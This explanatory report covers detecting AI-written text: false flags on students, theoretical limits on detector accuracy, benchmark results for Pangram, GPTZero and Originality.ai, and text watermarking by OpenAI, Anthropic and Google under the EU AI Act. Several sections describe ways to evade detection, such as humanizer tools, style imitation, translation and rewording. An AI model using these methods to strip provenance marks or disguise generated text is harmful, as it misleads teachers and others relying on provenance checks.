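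The gap is statistically significant but small, at about five extra flags per thousand posts, and it has no clear explanation. Liang and colleagues had traced the flags on non-native writers' essays to predictable wording, but the posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm which posters were autistic, and they suspect that the two groups overlapped, hiding part of the difference. Their result does not explain Newby's score, since they tested neither Turnitin nor student essays.

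### Detectors as one signal among several

Few defenders of detectors argue that a score alone should settle a case. According to Newsday, Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", but that the professor had also drawn on ten years of grading and on the essay's content. Commercial detectors can also have much lower false-positive rates than the classifier did. Bloomberg Businessweek ran GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 college application essays written before ChatGPT came out, and the detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them. At that rate, the example of 200 essays would produce two to four wrongful flags instead of 16.

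Even a weak signal can help when a teacher combines it with other evidence. In the same example, the classifier's "likely" label raised the chance of AI authorship from 10% to 24%. Suppose the student then cannot explain the essay's argument, and that this happens ten times as often (an invented figure) with AI-written essays as with essays students wrote themselves. The chance rises to 76%, provided the two signs are independent. A second detector is often not independent of the first, because detectors can share weaknesses, as those that Liang and colleagues tested did with non-native writers.

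Some objections would apply even to better detectors. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that any useful detector that examines only the finished text will wrongly flag some students whose natural style overlaps with AI writing. It recommends checking error rates separately for each group of students. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that commercial detectors often flag work that a student wrote with permitted AI help, while students who cheat can avoid detection by running AI text through software that disguises it.

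A teacher who uses a flag as a lead also has to talk to the student before imposing a penalty. Quarterman learned of the accusation when he saw his zero, and Newby received his zero three days before his professor met with him. Some teachers now gather evidence of authorship from the whole class instead. DeJager describes teachers who ask students to show how they worked, add an oral part to written assignments, or have students write more in class.

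## What later research and practice show about detecting AI text

Whether teachers will always need such methods depends partly on why the classifier failed. AI text may have become too similar to human writing for any text detector to tell them apart, or OpenAI may have built a weak detector.

### A theoretical limit on detection

In March 2023, while the classifier was still online, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the AUC of any text detector has an upper limit. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the AI does. It is 0 if people and the AI are equally likely to write each text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

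TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Applying this rule at every threshold gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would score barely higher than the classifier's 0.66 on the challenge set. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

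The theorem doesn't establish how large TV actually is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human writing more closely, which would lower TV and make detection steadily harder. They concede that the true TV is extremely hard to estimate, because there are too many possible texts to count how often each occurs. Their evidence comes from two simplified experiments. In the first, they trained small networks on an artificial language, and TV fell as the networks grew. In the second, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced every word with its group label, and compared the resulting sequences with those from human web pages. The estimated TV again fell with model size. But this replacement discards most of the information a detector could use, so the second experiment can't show that the original texts were hard to tell apart.

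More capable models also don't necessarily write more like the average person. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models often use the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and overuse the word "quietly". Such habits can persist even when a model improves in most respects, and they keep the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text higher.

### Why more text helps

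Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but point out that it applies to a single sample of text. If a detector can examine several samples from the same source, the TV between sets of human and AI samples rises towards 1, and the limit on the AUC rises with it.

Coins show why. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time, which makes the TV between them 0.1. A single toss is almost useless for telling which coin someone is using, with an AUC of 0.55. After 100 tosses the AUC is about 0.92, and after 300 it is above 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for an AUC of ε grows at least in proportion to

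(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, but as long as TV is above zero, some number is enough.

The paper's main example is a social media account, which may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher often has one essay. A longer essay also helps, since each sentence adds evidence, but the sentences depend on each other and so add less than separate texts would. The argument also assumes that every sample has the same author, so it doesn't cover a student who writes half an essay and has an AI write the rest.

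Both results concern an ideal detector with the exact probabilities that people and the AI would write any given text. No real detector has these, so the classifier's AUC of 0.66 does not establish the limit. The classifier had itself improved on the GPT-2 detector, which scored only 0.43 on the same challenge set. When its top two labels were counted as flags, the classifier flagged 54% of the AI texts and 30% of the human ones. Sampling error aside, this gap means the TV for such texts is at least 0.24, and at that value the theorem would allow an AUC of up to 0.71. The true TV could be much higher, but only a better detector could show that.

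### Tests of newer detectors

Some people who often use AI for writing can detect AI text very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave hired readers 300 English non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. Some were also paraphrased or "humanized", meaning altered to pass as human writing. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong on one of the 300 articles. These readers looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

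A teacher reading alone is unlikely to have the same success. Readers with little experience of AI writing performed at about chance, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Accuracy varied among the experienced readers. One caught only 17% of the unaltered o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones, and another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round.

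*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on a larger collection. The researchers took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each: GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They declared no conflicts of interest. Jabarian received funding from two University of Chicago centres and the research programme of Google Cloud; Google makes Gemini but none of the detectors.

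Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on text from the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also used 495 human passages by 99 established writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. The models wrote 297 passages from a short prompt and another 297 in imitation of the human writers. For each of the second set, the model read five passages by one writer and was told to imitate that writer's style. All passages were about 500 words long.

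The table gives Jabarian and Imas's results at a score threshold of 0.5, with a range across the four models, and Epoch AI's results at each detector's default setting.

| Detector | Human text flagged (2025) | AI text missed (2025) | Human text flagged (2026) | AI text missed, short prompt (2026) | AI text missed, imitated style (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
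| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 4% | 0% | 18% |

These results show that AI text was detectable, at least when an AI wrote the whole passage and nobody tried to hide it. Pangram flagged no human passages in the 2025 test and missed at most 2.7% of any model's passages, so the TV for that material must have been about 0.97 or more. Jabarian and Imas also ran an open-source detector that, like OpenAI's 2019 detector, was trained on GPT-2 output. Its AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 on the same material, while Pangram's never fell below 0.997. Anyone with only the old detector could easily have concluded that the newer models' text was undetectable.

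The comparison with the classifier is still indirect because neither team used OpenAI's challenge set, which may have been harder, or tested student essays. Even with zero false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each writer contributed five passages.

### Where detectors still fail

The detectors' clearest weakness in the 2026 results was imitation. All three missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific passages, and Pangram missed 48% of those Gemini wrote. This fits the theory of Sadasivan and colleagues, who had noted that a model could lower the total variation (TV) between AI and human text by mimicking a particular group of people. Epoch AI needed only five sample passages and an instruction to get these imitations, and a student could supply five old essays just as easily.

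Humanizers affect some detectors much more than others. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Russell and colleagues found that GPTZero caught 47% of humanized o1-pro articles and Pangram caught 90%.

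Short texts give a detector less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts as AI-generated, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages without scoring them.

None of these tests included texts that a person and an AI had written together. Jabarian and Imas point out that an AI might write a whole text, rephrase a non-native speaker's draft or only correct its grammar, and that institutions may want to treat these uses differently. Pangram and GPTZero can now return a "mixed" verdict, but Epoch AI's results don't show how accurate that verdict is for mixed documents. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram gave it to some passages written entirely by AI in imitation of a human style.

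### How a text watermark works

OpenAI's withdrawal note mentioned provenance techniques for text, and the main candidate was watermarking. A watermark deliberately adds a difference between AI and human writing, so detection doesn't have to rely on whatever differences already exist.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. In an example from Anthropic, the word after "The weather today was cold and" could be "overcast" or "grey", and either would suit most readers. With a watermark, the random number is computed from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words match them more often than expected by chance.

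In another watermarking scheme, described by Chakraborty and colleagues, the preceding words determine a "green" list of tokens, and the model favours tokens on that list. If half of all tokens are green at each step, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, and will reach 130 less than once in 50,000 texts. A text with 130 is therefore almost certainly watermarked. In a 50-token text, about the same proportion is 33 green tokens, which a human writer would reach by chance about once in 60 texts.

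A watermark also needs places where the model can choose between several suitable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so that word can't carry the signal. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of it, and when a model proofreads a text, only the few words it changes carry any.

Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarking can make a model's text differ enough from human writing, as measured by total variation distance, to bring the upper limit on a detector's AUC close to 1 (perfect detection). Watermarking should also be fairer to people who write in a plain or formulaic style, since simple vocabulary doesn't make their text more likely to match a secret key. But each key works only for one developer's text.

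### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had built the tool and held it back. Willison (2024) wrote in a blog post about the report that OpenAI had evidently had working prototypes for a couple of years. The report also described a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, when the classifier was still online, in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

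The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI then confirmed the watermark's existence and explained its hesitation. The watermark survived small changes such as paraphrasing, but OpenAI called it "trivial" to defeat by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters between words and then removing them. OpenAI also feared that the tool could unfairly affect non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English, and that even a low false-positive rate would matter across large volumes of text.

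Easy evasion can't have been the deciding factor by itself, because OpenAI had released the classifier while warning that people could evade it. The concern about non-native speakers is mostly about how people would interpret a detection, even an accurate one. Detecting a watermark in an essay that ChatGPT had polished would be correct, but a teacher might treat the result as proof that ChatGPT had written the essay.

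### Images first, then text

OpenAI moved sooner on images, which its White House commitment covered. In 2024 it began attaching signed metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model, following C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Screenshots and file conversions can remove such metadata, so OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, in May 2026, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). At the same time, it opened a web page where anyone can check an image for either signal. It extended both the watermark and the page to audio in July. The page gives no firm answer when it finds no signal, because the signals can be lost.

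According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and requires developers to mark AI output, including text, in a way that machines can detect. Information Age reported an exception for "very short text". AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until the end of the year to comply. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations signed the Code of Practice on compliance that the European Commission published in June 2026.

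Information Age reported that Google was already watermarking most of its AI text with SynthID, and Anthropic adopted a version of the same method. Claude models released on or after 2 August carry the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, though six older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit it by region.

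OpenAI took longer, announcing a text watermark on 5 October 2026, more than three years after withdrawing the classifier. *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, endorsed the Code but listed provenance signals only for images. At the end of July, the company's *EU AI Act* help page still mentioned no watermark for text. OpenAI described text watermarking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* as an early technology with "significant limitations".

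Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the watermark, textGrain, was to reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers using OpenAI's API can switch it on anywhere for selected models, but it is off by default outside the EU. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

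Watermark detection works far better than the classifier on unedited text. Suppose again that a school checks 200 essays and AI wrote 20 of them. If all 20 came from a watermarked OpenAI model and the 80% rate applied, the detector would flag 16 of them and about 2 of the 180 human-written essays. About nine in ten flags would be correct, compared with about one in four for the classifier's top label. Students could still avoid detection by rewording the text or using a model without a watermark.

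A correct flag wouldn't prove who wrote the essay, either. Anthropic warns that its watermark can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it would hand in a fully watermarked text, even though the argument was the student's own.

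Few teachers can check for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to selected kinds of organisation, including educational ones. OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".
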